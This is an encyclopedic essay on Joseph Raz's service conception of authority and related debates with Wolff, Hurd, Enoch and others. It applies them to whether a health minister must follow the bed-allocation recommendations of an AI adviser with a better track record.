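# Raz's service conception of authority and whether people must follow the advice of superhuman AI

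## What is authority, and how does it differ from advice?

Authority, in legal and political philosophy, is the standing to settle what other people are to do. Parents claim it over their children, officers over soldiers, employers over staff and states over everyone on their territory. Adults can think for themselves, so philosophers have long asked what could justify it. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described the problem as "the possible justification of subjecting one's will to that of another". His solution, the service conception of authority, is that authorities exist to help the people under them act on reasons those people already have. Roughly, one party has authority over a person when she would act better on her own reasons by following its instructions than by relying on her own judgment.

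Raz had human authorities in mind, above all governments, but that rough statement isn't limited to human beings. Read literally, it seems to imply that any AI system whose recommendations are reliably better than a person's own judgment has authority over her, and that she is mistaken whenever she goes against it.

Suppose a health minister decides each winter which hospitals get extra beds. An AI adviser recommends an allocation, and for years its allocations have turned out better than hers. The law still leaves the decision to her, and she may override the adviser by deciding against its recommendation. Her relation to the hospital managers, who must carry out her allocation, is an ordinary example of authority. It is harder to say whether the adviser has authority over her, because the word "authority" has several meanings.

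### Kinds of authority

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia gives her patient a reason to believe that he has it. An officer who orders a soldier to move a truck gives him a reason to move it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) defines a theoretical authority as someone whose judgments are reasons for belief, like the doctor, and a practical authority as someone whose instructions are reasons for action, like the officer. The adviser's record makes it a strong candidate for theoretical authority on a question such as which allocation will leave the fewest patients waiting, but that does not mean the minister has to do anything because the adviser recommended it.

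Some philosophers would narrow the gap between authority and advice. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd holds that the idea of practical authority is incoherent, so she treats political authorities as theoretical authorities about duties and reasons that people already have. A government would then resemble a very good doctor for the whole country, and a good enough AI adviser might differ from it only in degree. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, start from a more modest definition, on which practical authority is simply normative authority over action instead of belief. An adviser could perhaps meet that definition. Raz's problem also involves the subjection of one person's will to another's, which is what seems to need a justification.

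Authority also differs from power. Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, imagines handing his wallet to a thief who holds him at gunpoint. The thief can make him pay but has no right to the money. Most people think the government does have a right to their taxes, and Wolff points out that we speak of cheating the tax office but not of cheating a thief.

Most people may be wrong about the tax office. A party has de facto authority when people generally follow its directives and many of them do so because they take it to have authority. It has legitimate authority when its directives actually bind them. A regime can have de facto authority for centuries without being legitimate. Writers outside political philosophy, often following the sociologist Max Weber, use "legitimate" for what political philosophers call de facto, which causes much confusion. If the minister's officials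 began to send the adviser's allocations straight to the hospitals, and the managers took them to be binding, the adviser would have de facto authority over the managers, but whether it had legitimate authority would remain an open question.

Good reasons to comply do not settle that question either. Wolff notes that a government with no right to rule may still command what people ought to do anyway, or that defying it may do more harm than submitting. Similarly, the minister could have excellent reasons to accept the adviser's recommendation every winter even if the adviser had no authority over her.

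### Commands and advice

A directive is an instruction meant to settle what its addressee is to do, whereas advice leaves the decision with the addressee. This contrast is less clear in practice. Raz says that authority "removes the decision from one person to another", but the philosopher David Owens objects in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that a doctor's advice can do the same. A patient who cannot weigh the medical considerations and does what his doctor recommends has let her decide. Advice also aims at action, not only at belief. Someone whose doctor has convinced him that he ought to go to hospital, but who stays at home out of fear, believes her but has not taken her advice. He may even have an obligation to take it, because he owes it to his family to stay healthy or has promised his insurer that he will.

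The doctor cannot create that obligation by declaring it. Owens defines a command as communicating the intention to put someone under an obligation by that very communication. The patient's obligation comes from his family or his promise, and the doctor can only remind him of it. Requests resemble advice in this respect. If Tom asks his friend James to help him move house, loyalty may well oblige James to come, but James would be puzzled and dismayed if Tom ordered him to.

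The difference matters when people assign blame. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car, and the army turns out not to need it. On Owens's account, the soldier can refer the angry owner to the officer and need not feel guilty, because responsibility for the confiscation has passed to the officer. The soldier is still responsible for checking that the order is within the officer's remit and does not require an atrocity, and for how he carries it out. Had the officer only asked, the two would share responsibility for the confiscation. Some philosophers doubt that a declaration can shift blame this way, since blame seems to depend on what the agent knew and wanted. Owens replies that every competent agent must answer for what he has done, but that pointing to the person who now has to justify it can be an adequate answer.

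Even if he is wrong about soldiers, his point about advice is persuasive. If a minister accepts an adviser's recommendation to cut hospital beds and patients suffer, she cannot pass responsibility to the adviser, because the decision was hers.

### Reasons that come from the source

The reasons for doing something normally come from its merits. When you decide whether to exercise, for example, you weigh the health benefits against the time it takes. N. P. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, contrasts this with a parent who sends a child to bed and, when asked why, answers "Because I told you to." That reason doesn't depend on the merits of going to bed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such reasons content-independent, and the idea goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who distinguished command from counsel in the seventeenth century.

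Adams varies the example to show what such a reason does depend on. If the parent says "Eat your peas" instead of "Go to bed", the child has an equally weighty reason to obey. If a stranger says "Go to bed", the child has no such reason. The source of the command therefore determines whether there is a reason and how weighty it is, while the content determines only which action it is a reason for.

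A content-independent reason can be outweighed. Adams compares it to the reason you have to drink from a cup that someone you love gave you. You have that reason whatever the cup holds, but if it holds poison, you have a much stronger reason not to drink. Authority also has a limited scope. A manager can tell staff to do a task that they think is inefficient, but may have no authority to make them do something dangerous or immoral. Theorists disagree about how a directive within that scope defeats the reasons against it. Some think it outweighs them, while Raz holds that it replaces them, which he calls pre-emption.

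The minister's adviser is a hard case for this distinction. Suppose it recommends sending the beds north and she signs without knowing why. She would have signed had it recommended the south, so she seems to act because of who spoke rather than what it said. Yet Adams allows that reasons for belief can be content-independent too, and thinks this is important for understanding expertise, so relying on the adviser's word need not amount to obeying it. One way to tell the two apart is to suppose that the source has made an error. If the minister learns that a clerk gave the adviser last year's admission figures, the recommendation no longer gives her a reason to act, because it mattered only as evidence of where the beds would do most good. An order can still bind after such a discovery. Owens thinks that wrongheaded orders are often valid, within limits, and a subordinate who spots the mistake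 may have a duty to carry on until the superior withdraws the order.

### Wolff's case against obedience

Wolff thought that nobody could have such a duty. He argued that anyone with free will and reason has an obligation to take responsibility for her actions. That involves trying to work out what she ought to do by gathering knowledge, reflecting on her motives and predicting outcomes, and then making the final decision herself. Following Kant, Wolff calls this condition autonomy. To obey is to do what someone tells you to do because he tells you to do it. A person who obeys lets someone else's word replace the inquiry she ought to have made. So if people have a continuing obligation to be autonomous, no state can have subjects with a duty to obey it, and no state is legitimate. This view is called philosophical anarchism.

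Wolff's philosophical anarchism does not require anyone to break the law. If everyone else on a sinking ship is following the captain's orders about the lifeboats, an autonomous passenger may decide to follow them too, because confusion would be harmful. She would do the same if the crowd were following another passenger's orders, and she does not recognise a right to command in either case.

Wolff thinks an autonomous person can listen to advice so long as she determines for herself whether it is good. He says people may learn about their moral obligations from others as a mathematician learns from colleagues, by seeing that their arguments are valid, but not as people learn from an explorer, by believing his account of places they cannot see. The minister might accept a forecast of flu admissions the way people accept the explorer's account. But a verdict on which hospital ought to get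 the beds is partly moral, so if the minister accepts it without being able to follow the grounds for it, she falls short of Wolff's standard, even though nobody has given her an order.

Wolff's argument has weak points, some of which follow from his own concessions. He grants that a patient who puts himself in his doctor's hands gives up his autonomy about his health, and that this is reasonable. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. But if it is sometimes reasonable to give up one's own judgment, the duty to keep it can hardly be absolute, and Wolff's readers need to know when it does not apply. Wolff also concedes in his preface that he has assumed an entire ethical theory, so a reader who doubts that autonomy is a duty will find little in his argument to persuade her.

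Raz accepts the value of autonomy more or less as Wolff describes it, but replies that following a directive can be a way of acting on one's own reasons. Noam Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if this reply succeeds, it does not remove the tension between authority and autonomy, because one aspect of a person's autonomy then gives way to another. Gur also notes that Raz himself doubts that there is a general obligation to obey the law, and that he disagrees with Wolff about the much stronger claim that justified authority is impossible in principle.

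### Liberties, powers and rights

If some authorities are legitimate, their legitimacy might consist in any of three statuses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes. An authority may have a liberty to enforce, which means it does nothing wrong when it issues directives and backs them with force, even if nobody has a duty to obey them. It may have a power to impose duties. This is a normative power, the ability to change what people owe, or what they may do, by following a set procedure. People use such a power on themselves when they make promises. A state that sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour claims to use one on drivers, who would then have a duty to keep to that limit because the state chose it. An authority may also have a right to be obeyed. It then has both the liberty and the power, and its subjects owe it their obedience, so a driver who speeds wrongs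 the state. Wolff understands authority in this last way, and describes the duty to obey as a duty to the person who commands.

Authority over someone and the right to coerce them can each exist without the other. Owens repeats Raz's example of neighbours whose bonfire fills your garden with smoke. You have no authority to order them to put it out, though you may well have the right to make them stop by threatening to light bonfires of your own. Conversely, a parent may be entitled to tell a child to stay at home without being entitled to lock the door.

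The minister presumably has all three over the hospital managers. She may withhold money from a hospital that ignores her allocation, the managers have a duty to open the wards she assigns to them, and a manager who refuses wrongs the government the minister acts for. But the adviser cannot enforce its recommendations, and few people would think that she wrongs a piece of software by ignoring it. If its record gives it any authority, this is most likely the power to impose duties, so that recommending an allocation would give her a duty to adopt it. Raz's account can apply to her case because it concentrates on this kind of power.

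### Three questions about the minister

Suppose that one winter the minister thinks the adviser has made a mistake and sends the beds elsewhere. Whether it was irrational to override the adviser is a question about evidence. It depends on how much weight her own judgment deserves against that of an adviser with a better record, and on whether she knew something the adviser did not.

Owens holds that people who ignore decisive reasons may seem foolish but are open to blame only if they had an obligation. So the minister might reason badly in overriding the advice without breaching any duty to the adviser. But she does have duties to patients, and overriding the advice carelessly could wrong them even if the adviser had no authority over her.

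She might never override the adviser. Each winter she reads the recommendation, finds no good reason to depart from it, and signs. Even if she is rational and right to sign every time, it would still be unclear whether she or the adviser governs the hospitals.

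## What does Raz's service conception say?

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz introduces his theory with the case of two people who cannot settle a dispute and agree to abide by an arbitrator's decision. His decision gives them both a reason to do as he says. He should base it on reasons they already had, such as what they promised each other and which of them caused the loss. The decision then replaces those reasons. The losing party cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the evidence favoured her, since assessing the evidence was the arbitrator's job. But Raz allows her to ignore the decision if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk when he heard the case, or if important new evidence turns up.

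Raz generalises from this case to two theses. The dependence thesis concerns how authorities should decide, and the pre-emption thesis concerns how their directives affect their recipients' reasons. He adds the normal justification thesis, his test of who has authority.

The arbitrator is a misleading model in one respect, because the two people gave him his authority by agreeing to accept his decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view that nobody may rule an adult without the adult's consent back to John Locke. Raz gives consent only a secondary role, so if the adviser passes his test, it could have authority over the health minister even though she never agreed to follow it.

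### The dependence thesis

According to the dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them and are relevant to what those people should do. Raz knows that many authorities fail to do this, and he intends the thesis as a standard for judging them.

A person's reasons can differ from her interests. A soldier has reasons to defend his country that conflict with his interest in staying alive, so an order that puts him in danger can still meet the standard. Each hospital manager would like more beds for his own hospital, but he also has reason to care about patients elsewhere. The minister's allocation should reflect that reason even when his hospital loses a ward.

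The dependence thesis also allows authorities to create new duties. Citizens have good reasons to share the cost of hospitals, but those reasons don't settle whether the tax rate should be 20 or 21 percent. When a government picks 20 percent, it acts on reasons citizens already have and gives them a new duty to pay that rate.

The dependence thesis gives one reason why a better adviser may not be an authority. Suppose the adviser's allocations are better because they leave fewer patients waiting. The minister has reason to shorten waiting lists, but she also has reason to keep a promise to a town that lost its hospital, to treat regions fairly and to protect patients who are too frail to travel. If the adviser's recommendations take no account of these other reasons, its record shows that it does better on one of her reasons, but not that she would do better on all of them together by following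 it.

### The normal justification thesis

According to Raz, to show that someone has authority over a person, it is normally enough to show that she would probably comply better with her reasons by accepting his directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow the reasons directly. These reasons must exist apart from the directives, since otherwise any order would justify itself. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz phrases the comparison slightly differently, as one between a person who intends to be guided by the directives and one who doesn't.

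Raz lists several ways to pass the test. An authority may know more than its subjects, or be less prone to bias and temptation. Sometimes people who aim directly at a goal are likely to miss it and would do better to follow a rule. Some decisions take so much time and worry that they aren't worth making oneself. An authority may also be able to achieve something that individuals have reason to want but cannot achieve alone. The adviser's most obvious claim to authority is that it knows more than the minister. It might also protect her from her own biases, since politicians have reasons unrelated to patients for favouring hospitals in marginal constituencies.

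The test does not require any special relationship between the parties. According to the Minnesota Law Review's summary of Raz's 2006 article, the most common moderate criticism comes from people who accept much of the theory but think political authority needs a bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps through consent or membership of a community. Whether or not that objection succeeds for governments, an adviser with no citizenship or constituents can be a candidate for authority only because the test requires no such bond.

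The result of the test varies from person to person because it depends on what each person would do without the authority. Raz imagines someone with wide and reliable knowledge of cars and an excellent moral character. He may have no reason to accept the government's authority over whether his car is fit for the road. An expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, and someone who has lived beside a river all her life may not be subject to its authority on navigating that river. But each of them may be subject to the same government's authority on other matters.

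Raz therefore expects legitimate authority to be piecemeal, but states claim far more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a state claims that its laws displace all its citizens' other reasons for acting, except where the law itself allows those reasons to count. On his account, few states, if any, have all the authority they claim.

The adviser's authority would also be piecemeal. Even if it outperforms health ministers on average, it may not outperform a minister who ran hospitals for thirty years before entering politics. It might do better than an inexperienced minister on flu beds but worse on maternity wards, where it has fewer past cases to learn from. An overall record can hide these differences, so anyone who claims that the adviser is better needs to specify whom it is better than and on what subject.

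Raz compares how well the minister would do by following the adviser with how well she would do by acting on her own judgment. He does not directly compare her accuracy with the adviser's. If the adviser's recommendations are excellent but so complicated that her officials carry out half of them wrongly, patients might do better under a simple plan of her own, even though the adviser's judgment is better than hers. A party has authority over her only if she does better by following it, which depends partly on how well she can follow it.

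### Authority without better judgment

An authority can pass Raz's test without knowing more than its subjects. Drivers, including experts on cars, have good reason to keep to the same side of the road, but nobody can work out which side by comparing the merits of left and right. A government that picks one side solves the problem if people expect each other to go along with its choice. Raz thinks the case for political authority rests largely on coordination problems like this one, in which what each person should do depends on what the others will do, and on cases in which everyone does worse if each person pursues their own aims separately.

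Much of the minister's authority over the hospital managers comes from the need for coordination. Ambulance crews must know where the free beds are, and a manager who opens a ward needs nurses whom another hospital might otherwise hire. No manager can settle these matters by thinking only about his own hospital. The minister's allocation gives the managers a common plan, and each does better to follow it even if his own plan would have been slightly better.

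However, a plan coordinates only the people who follow it. Raz concludes that a political authority can hardly be legitimate unless it also has de facto authority. The adviser's recommendation goes to the minister alone and coordinates nobody until she adopts it. If the managers received one allocation from her and a better one from the adviser, a manager who followed the adviser while everyone else followed the minister would make matters worse. So the minister can have authority over the managers even if the adviser is the better judge of where beds should go.

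Her position with the adviser is different because she makes the decision alone. Any authority it has over her must come mainly from its knowledge and freedom from bias.

### Two further conditions

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues that authority requires more than the prospect of better compliance with one's reasons. Under his independence condition, the matter must also be one on which it is better to act as one's reasons require than to decide for oneself. Suppose a matchmaker could pick a better husband for a woman than she could pick for herself. Most people would still think she should choose her own husband, because part of the value of a marriage lies in having chosen it. The matchmaker might give her excellent advice, but he would have no authority over her choice.

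The minister's case is less clear, because she decides on behalf of other people. Her patients have little reason to care whether she calculates expected flu admissions herself. They might care much more that an accountable person decides how to weigh an elderly patient's needs against a child's. If so, the adviser could have authority over the forecast but not over the weighing of needs, however good its answers were. How far the independence condition extends is a separate dispute.

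The 2006 article also contains the knowledge condition. An authority can help people act on their reasons only if they can tell that they should follow it. Raz therefore holds that people must be able to form a reliable belief about whether the authority is legitimate, though they don't need certainty or endless inquiries. Suppose an epidemiologist is the best judge in the country of how to allocate hospital beds, but nobody has any way of finding this out. If she sent the minister an allocation, the minister would have no duty to adopt it, even though patients would do better under it.

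The AI adviser has an advantage over the epidemiologist, because the minister has seen years of its results. Whether those results give her the reliable belief that Raz requires depends on how AI systems work and fail. Raz's test also concerns directives, and the adviser gives only advice, however good.

### The pre-emption thesis

The pre-emption thesis describes what happens when a party that has passed all these tests issues a directive. The directive is a reason to do what it requires, and the person who receives it should let it replace some of her other reasons, not add it to them all. *The Morality of Freedom* restricts the thesis to legitimate authority, so it cannot show that a party has authority. A minister who signs every recommendation unread has in practice let her adviser's judgment replace her own, but that doesn't mean she ought to.

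The idea relies on exclusionary reasons, Raz's term for reasons not to act on certain other reasons. He introduced the concept in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), and Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, quotes his later remark that its widespread use was "the only novel thesis this book advanced". One of Raz's examples in the book is Colin, who has promised his wife that he will decide about their son's education only on the basis of the son's interests. Colin is considering an expensive school, but if he pays the fees, he will have to stay in his job and cannot write the book he badly wants to write.

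Without the promise, he could weigh the book against the school. The promise gives him an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on his wish to write the book, however strong that wish is. If the promise only added weight to the other side, a strong enough wish to write would outweigh it. Raz calls ordinary reasons, such as the wish to write, first-order reasons. Exclusionary reasons are second-order reasons because they are about whether to act on other reasons.

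A directive from a legitimate authority combines a first-order reason to do the act with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It excludes only the reasons that the authority had the job of assessing. If a minister orders a ward opened, its manager may not keep it closed because he disagrees with the minister about flu, but he may keep it closed because the roof is about to collapse.

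Raz also means the exclusion to apply to action, not thought. He says there is "no objection to people forming their own judgment" on the merits. The manager can think the allocation is foolish, publish an article saying so and campaign for a different minister, as long as he opens the ward.

#### Why adding a directive counts reasons twice

Raz bases his argument for pre-emption on the dependence thesis, the thesis that a directive should already reflect the reasons for and against an action. Someone who adds the directive to those reasons therefore counts them twice, once directly and once through it.

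Suppose, for example, that long waiting lists favour sending the beds north, with a weight of 4. Expected flu admissions favour the south, with a weight of 3, and so does a shortage of nurses in the north, with a weight of 2. The south wins by 5 to 4. The adviser weighs the same three considerations and recommends the south. The minister then adds this recommendation as a further reason with a weight of 3, so she now has the south ahead by 8 to 4.

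That afternoon a burst pipe closes a ward in the south, which adds 2 to the north's total. The correct total is now 6 to 5 for the north, but the minister's total is 8 to 6 for the south, so she sends the beds to the wrong place. She has counted the waiting lists, the flu and the nurses twice, once directly and once through the recommendation. If she had let the recommendation replace those three considerations, she would have weighed a narrow lead for the south against the burst pipe, which the recommendation did not reflect.

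The argument succeeds against a person who adds a directive to her other reasons, but the minister has another alternative to pre-emption, which is to use the recommendation as evidence about whether she has weighed her reasons correctly. If she had given the flu a weight of 1 and then learned that the adviser recommends the south, she might conclude that she had underestimated the flu. She would avoid double counting without replacing her own judgment. To rule this out, Raz needs a separate argument, based on track records, that a person can match the authority's success only by letting its judgment replace hers entirely.

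### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Authorities make mistakes, and it would be strange if a directive were binding however wrong it was. But if a directive stopped being binding whenever it was mistaken, people would have to check each one against the underlying reasons before following it. They would then be relying on their own judgment again and would lose whatever they had gained by having an authority.

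Raz deals with this by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones, since a mistake's clarity is independent of its size. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, even though it may be off by less than one. Another total might be off by several thousand, yet nobody could tell without going through the addition step by step.

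Raz takes no position on whether clear mistakes deprive a directive of its force. They could do so without undermining authority, because a person can spot a clear mistake without repeating the reasoning that led to it. But he rejects a general exception for great mistakes that aren't clear, because people would have to repeat all the reasoning themselves to use it.

Suppose the adviser allocates two beds to a hospital that closed last summer. This mistake is small and clear, and the minister can correct it at a glance without calling into question her reliance on the adviser for everything else. Now suppose the adviser overestimates admissions in the north and puts three hundred beds in the wrong place, and only a complete new forecast would reveal this. This mistake is great and unclear. If the adviser had authority over her, the mere possibility of such a mistake would not entitle her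 to set the recommendation aside.

High stakes do not make the minister's own forecast more accurate. If it is worse than the adviser's, it will also be worse when three hundred beds depend on it. Raz can still accept part of the common view that one should check more carefully when more lives are at stake. High stakes are a reason to test the adviser thoroughly before relying on it, and to arrange for independent forecasts if the minister's officials can produce good ones.

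*The Morality of Freedom* holds, however, that mistakes about the limits of an authority's power make a decision void, whether or not they are great or clear. A minister with power over beds cannot order a manager to dismiss a surgeon, even if she believes that the law permits it. Defects in how someone reached a decision also count against it, as with the drunken arbitrator or an adviser working from last year's admission figures.

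### How the theory answers Wolff

Raz replies to Wolff's case against obedience by arguing that the main purpose of the ability to act on one's own judgment is to enable people to do what they have reason to do. Someone who follows a directive because she sees that it will help her do this better is therefore using her judgment. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz compares this to other ways of not deciding on the spot, such as making a promise, taking advice or relying on devices like alarm clocks and speed limiters. People do not usually think that setting an alarm means giving up their autonomy.

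She also still has to use her own judgment after she has accepted an authority. She has to work out whether it passes Raz's test for her and on which subjects, watch for signs that it has exceeded its powers, and notice considerations that its directives do not exclude. The independence condition leaves her to decide for herself on matters where doing so is more important than deciding correctly.

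However, Raz says that one should follow an authority on the subjects where it is legitimate, regardless of one's own view of the merits, and he accepts the word "blindly" for this. He and Wolff really disagree on this point. Both think that people are responsible for what they do, but Wolff thinks a responsible person must reach her own conclusion each time she acts, while Raz thinks she can meet her responsibility by choosing carefully whom to rely on.

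The minister might find Raz more persuasive than Wolff in a busy winter, when she cannot investigate every bed in the country without neglecting vaccines and staffing. But this reply to Wolff assumes that she has chosen the adviser carefully. If she relies on it because her predecessor did, she has not made the inquiry that either Wolff or Raz demands.

### Is pre-emption irrational?

Hurd argues in *Challenging Authority* (1991) that obedience poses a problem for rationality more than for autonomy. She imagines a driver at a red light at two in the morning, with perfect visibility and an empty road. She asks how it can be rational for the driver to wait just because the light is red, if reason requires people to act on the balance of reasons as they see it.

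Raz's answer is that the balance of first-order reasons does not settle what a person ought to do, since she may also have second-order reasons not to act on some of them. Hurd doubts that such reasons exist and examines an example Raz uses to introduce them. Someone exhausted after a long day receives a business offer that she must accept or reject that night. She thinks the offer looks good, but she doesn't trust her judgment when she is tired, so she turns it down. Raz thinks her tiredness is a reason not to act on her reasons for accepting. Hurd replies that it is only a reason to believe she may have assessed the offer badly, which a rational person takes into account like any other evidence about her first-order reasons.

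Hurd seems to be right about this example. A tired person who knows that most hasty deals turn out badly has an ordinary reason to refuse one that she cannot assess properly, so she does not need to exclude any reasons. Himma (2024) goes further in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, arguing that exclusionary reasons never contribute anything to deliberation that other reasons could not.

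Promises are a harder case for the critics. Hurd considers a man who promises his sister to look after their mother while the sister is away, but tires of it after a few days and hires a companion. Many people, like Raz, would say that he wasn't entitled to treat his boredom as a reason to stop. Hurd replies that this shows only that people think promises are important, not that it is rational to exclude such reasons. She accepts that her view may require philosophers to rethink promising as well as law. Readers who are more confident that promises exclude some reasons than that rationality always requires weighing every reason will count this against her view.

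Her deeper argument is that obedience leaves a person with no rational basis for acting. If a command bars people from acting on the reasons against an act, continuing to think about those reasons is pointless or risky. They do not need the reasons in favour either, because the command is sufficient. All that remains is the fact that someone gave the command. If that fact were enough to make an act rational, it would be rational to stand on one's head or fly a kamikaze mission when ordered to. If something else makes the act rational, then the fact of the command does not justify it, and a person who acts only on that fact acts irrationally.

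Part of this argument depends on inferring a ban on thinking about certain reasons from a ban on acting on them. Hurd notes that Raz sometimes writes as if the two were the same, although he denies it elsewhere. The inference is doubtful even from the subject's own point of view, because the minister has good reasons to keep thinking about a recommendation she will probably adopt. She may spot a clear mistake or find that the adviser lacked a relevant fact, and she can compare her own view with the eventual results to check whether she should still rely on the adviser.

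Raz can also deny that a command alone makes it rational to obey. It is rational to follow a directive when it comes from a legitimate authority acting within its powers, and an authority is legitimate only if following it helps people act better on their ordinary reasons. Such an authority would rarely order someone to stand on her head. A person therefore considers the merits when deciding whether to rely on an authority, but not again each time she receives a directive.

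Hurd anticipates this reply and describes it as a two-stage procedure, in which someone first checks the authority's legitimacy and limits and then obeys without reopening the question. She thinks the procedure has problems too serious for it to save practical authority. The driver at the red light illustrates the main one. Perhaps drivers who treat red lights as binding have fewer accidents than drivers who judge each junction for themselves. But why should that general fact make this driver wait when she can see that the road is empty?

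A defender of Raz could reply that drivers who judge for themselves also feel sure the road is empty, and some of them are wrong. However, if this driver can reliably tell which junctions are safe, she would not do better by following the lights at those junctions, so they have no authority over her there unless her waiting serves some other purpose, such as keeping up a habit that protects people in daylight. This reply avoids the charge of irrationality but gives up some of the authority it was meant to defend, and it gives up more as a person can reliably identify more exceptions.

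The charge that pre-emption ignores the facts applies only to some of the facts the minister has. If she knows about a burst pipe that was missing from the adviser's data, Raz does not ask her to ignore it. But if the adviser has authority over her and had every figure that she has, Raz thinks she should sign even if she is sure it weighed them badly, because the authority replaces her confidence in her own weighing. Hurd agrees that disregarding a reliable adviser may be irrational, but she treats its recommendation as evidence about the reasons the minister already has, and believes that only those reasons bind the minister.

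## Can an AI adviser meet Raz's conditions?

The dispute between Raz and Hurd matters to the health minister only if the adviser has authority over her. The adviser's record of better allocations counts in its favour, but a good record is not enough under Raz's theory. The adviser would have to issue directives, not just advice, and should base them on the reasons that apply to her. She would also have to be able to find out that she does better by following it.

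### Can software issue a directive?

The adviser's reports present its allocations as recommendations, but its developer could edit a template so that next winter's report began "You must send forty beds north." It is hard to believe that this edit would give the minister a new duty. If the adviser cannot issue directives, the reason must be something other than its wording.

Some of Raz's conditions are easy to meet. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) identifies two capacities that Raz thinks any party claiming authority needs. It must be able to communicate its directives to the people concerned, and they must be able to tell what a directive requires without weighing the reasons for and against it. The adviser has both, since every November it sends the minister a list of hospitals and bed numbers, which she can read without first working out who needs the beds most.

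Raz also requires a directive to represent, or at least be taken to represent, some agent's view of how its recipients ought to behave. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) calls this the agency condition. It follows from the idea that authorities stand between people and their reasons, since nobody can base a directive on people's reasons without a view of what those reasons require. A river gauge reading of four metres may give the villagers downstream an excellent reason to leave, but it is not a view about what they should do.

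The adviser is less like a gauge than this suggests, because its output concerns what the minister should do and may include arguments. If she and her officials treat the output as a view about beds, that may be enough to meet the agency condition. But the condition concerns only whether a claim to authority makes sense, so a party can meet it and still have no authority.

The philosopher David Enoch sets a stricter standard. In *Giving Practical Reasons*, he describes himself writing a mediocre paper on a topic that does not interest you. You have no reason to read the draft until he asks you to look at it. Enoch calls giving a reason in this way robust reason-giving. In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, he distinguishes it from pointing out a reason that someone already has, and from changing the facts so that an existing reason applies. A shop that raises its prices does the latter. As Jotwell,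 a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains, the shop's customers already had a reason to limit their spending, and the new price makes that reason relevant to what they buy. Enoch thinks commands work in the same way as requests, except that they aim to impose a duty.

In *Because I Said So*, the legal philosopher William Edmundson quotes Enoch's definition of robust reason-giving. To attempt it, a speaker must intend to give someone a reason to act and must communicate that intention. She must also intend him to recognise it and his reason to depend on his recognising it. The attempt succeeds only if he recognises these intentions and gives them an appropriate role in his reasoning. There must also be some independent principle that makes her say-so count, such as a principle that managers ought to do what a legitimate minister tells them.

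The minister's letters to hospital managers fit this description. When she writes "Open ward six", she intends the manager to have a duty to open it, wants him to see that she intends this, and expects the duty to arise because she has said so. The adviser probably has no such intentions when it produces "Send forty beds north". Its developers built it to find allocations that leave few patients waiting, and its output seems to point out a reason the minister already had, since the facts favoured the north before the adviser produced anything.

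Enoch's standard may be too strict. Edmundson imagines that you ask a colleague to read your draft, the head of department overhears, and the colleague reads it to impress the head. On Enoch's account your request has failed, because your asking was not the colleague's reason for reading. Edmundson replies that people who make requests or give commands usually don't care why others comply, and often hope that those others have their own reasons. He adds that people can't easily choose which of their reasons to act on, and compares this to an experiment in which psychologists told people not to think of a white bear and most could not stop.

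If Edmundson is right, Enoch can drop the requirement that the speaker intend the listener to act on the speaker's say-so. But this does not help the adviser much, because Edmundson still thinks that anyone who tries to exercise authority intends to make a moral principle apply. Kokešová (2023), in *Robust Reason-Giving vs. Mere Triggering Reason-Giving*, makes an objection more promising for the adviser, that Enoch's conditions exclude small children and animals, who seem able to make requests. A dog that drops its lead at your feet seems to be asking for a walk, even if it has no intentions about what you recognise.

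A system with simple goals might therefore be able to make a request, but it might not be able to issue a command, because a command is meant to impose a duty. Edmundson points out that giving people reasons is easy, because most reasons are weak, but giving them duties is much harder. A dog may ask for a walk by dropping its lead, but hardly anyone thinks this puts its owner under a duty.

Himma, in *The Nature of Authority*, rules out the adviser more directly. He argues that beings can have authority over one another only if they are aware of themselves and others, can communicate, have intelligible goals, and have some grasp of what others must do to achieve those goals. In his view a dog is self-aware in the relevant sense, although a box is not. An adviser without self-awareness would fail his test however well it allocated beds. But Himma is describing the concept behind people's existing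 use of the word "authority", which developed without AI advisers in mind. His analysis explains why it sounds odd to call software an authority, but it cannot settle whether software could bind anyone.

### Is it enough to do the job?

Someone could reply that Raz justifies authority by the service it provides, so anything that provides that service should qualify. If the minister does better by following the adviser, whether the adviser has intentions seems irrelevant.

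Rabanos and Spaić give this reply some support. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire act that the city's 35 councillors had adopted. He had used a 49-word prompt and kept quiet about the source because he thought the council would otherwise refuse to vote on the act. Rabanos and Spaić argue that chatbots produce legal texts without intending anything, and that this is evidence that law does not need an intention behind it. They also note that a body with many members does not have intentions as a person does, so people identify its intention by the procedure it followed.

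But the act bound people in Porto Alegre only because the councillors voted for it. The case is good evidence that an authority need not write its own directives, but much weaker evidence that a text can bind people without an authority adopting it.

The functional reply also implies duties that people do not have. Many people get up on time more reliably if they obey an alarm clock, but nobody thinks they have a duty to obey it. One could answer that the adviser, unlike a clock, assesses people's reasons, and that this ability can take the place of intention. This improves the reply, but a good doctor also weighs her patient's reasons, and her advice is still only advice. Something other than the quality of her judgment distinguishes her from an officer giving orders. Raz and Enoch locate the difference partly in what a speaker is trying to do, and Adams would add that the speaker needs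 the standing to do it.

Perhaps the authority belongs to someone behind the adviser. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, treat legitimacy as a question of why the people who control automated systems are entitled to make the decisions. The adviser's developer is a poor candidate. Its engineers may want the product to be useful, but they have no view about beds in the north and may never have seen the admission figures.

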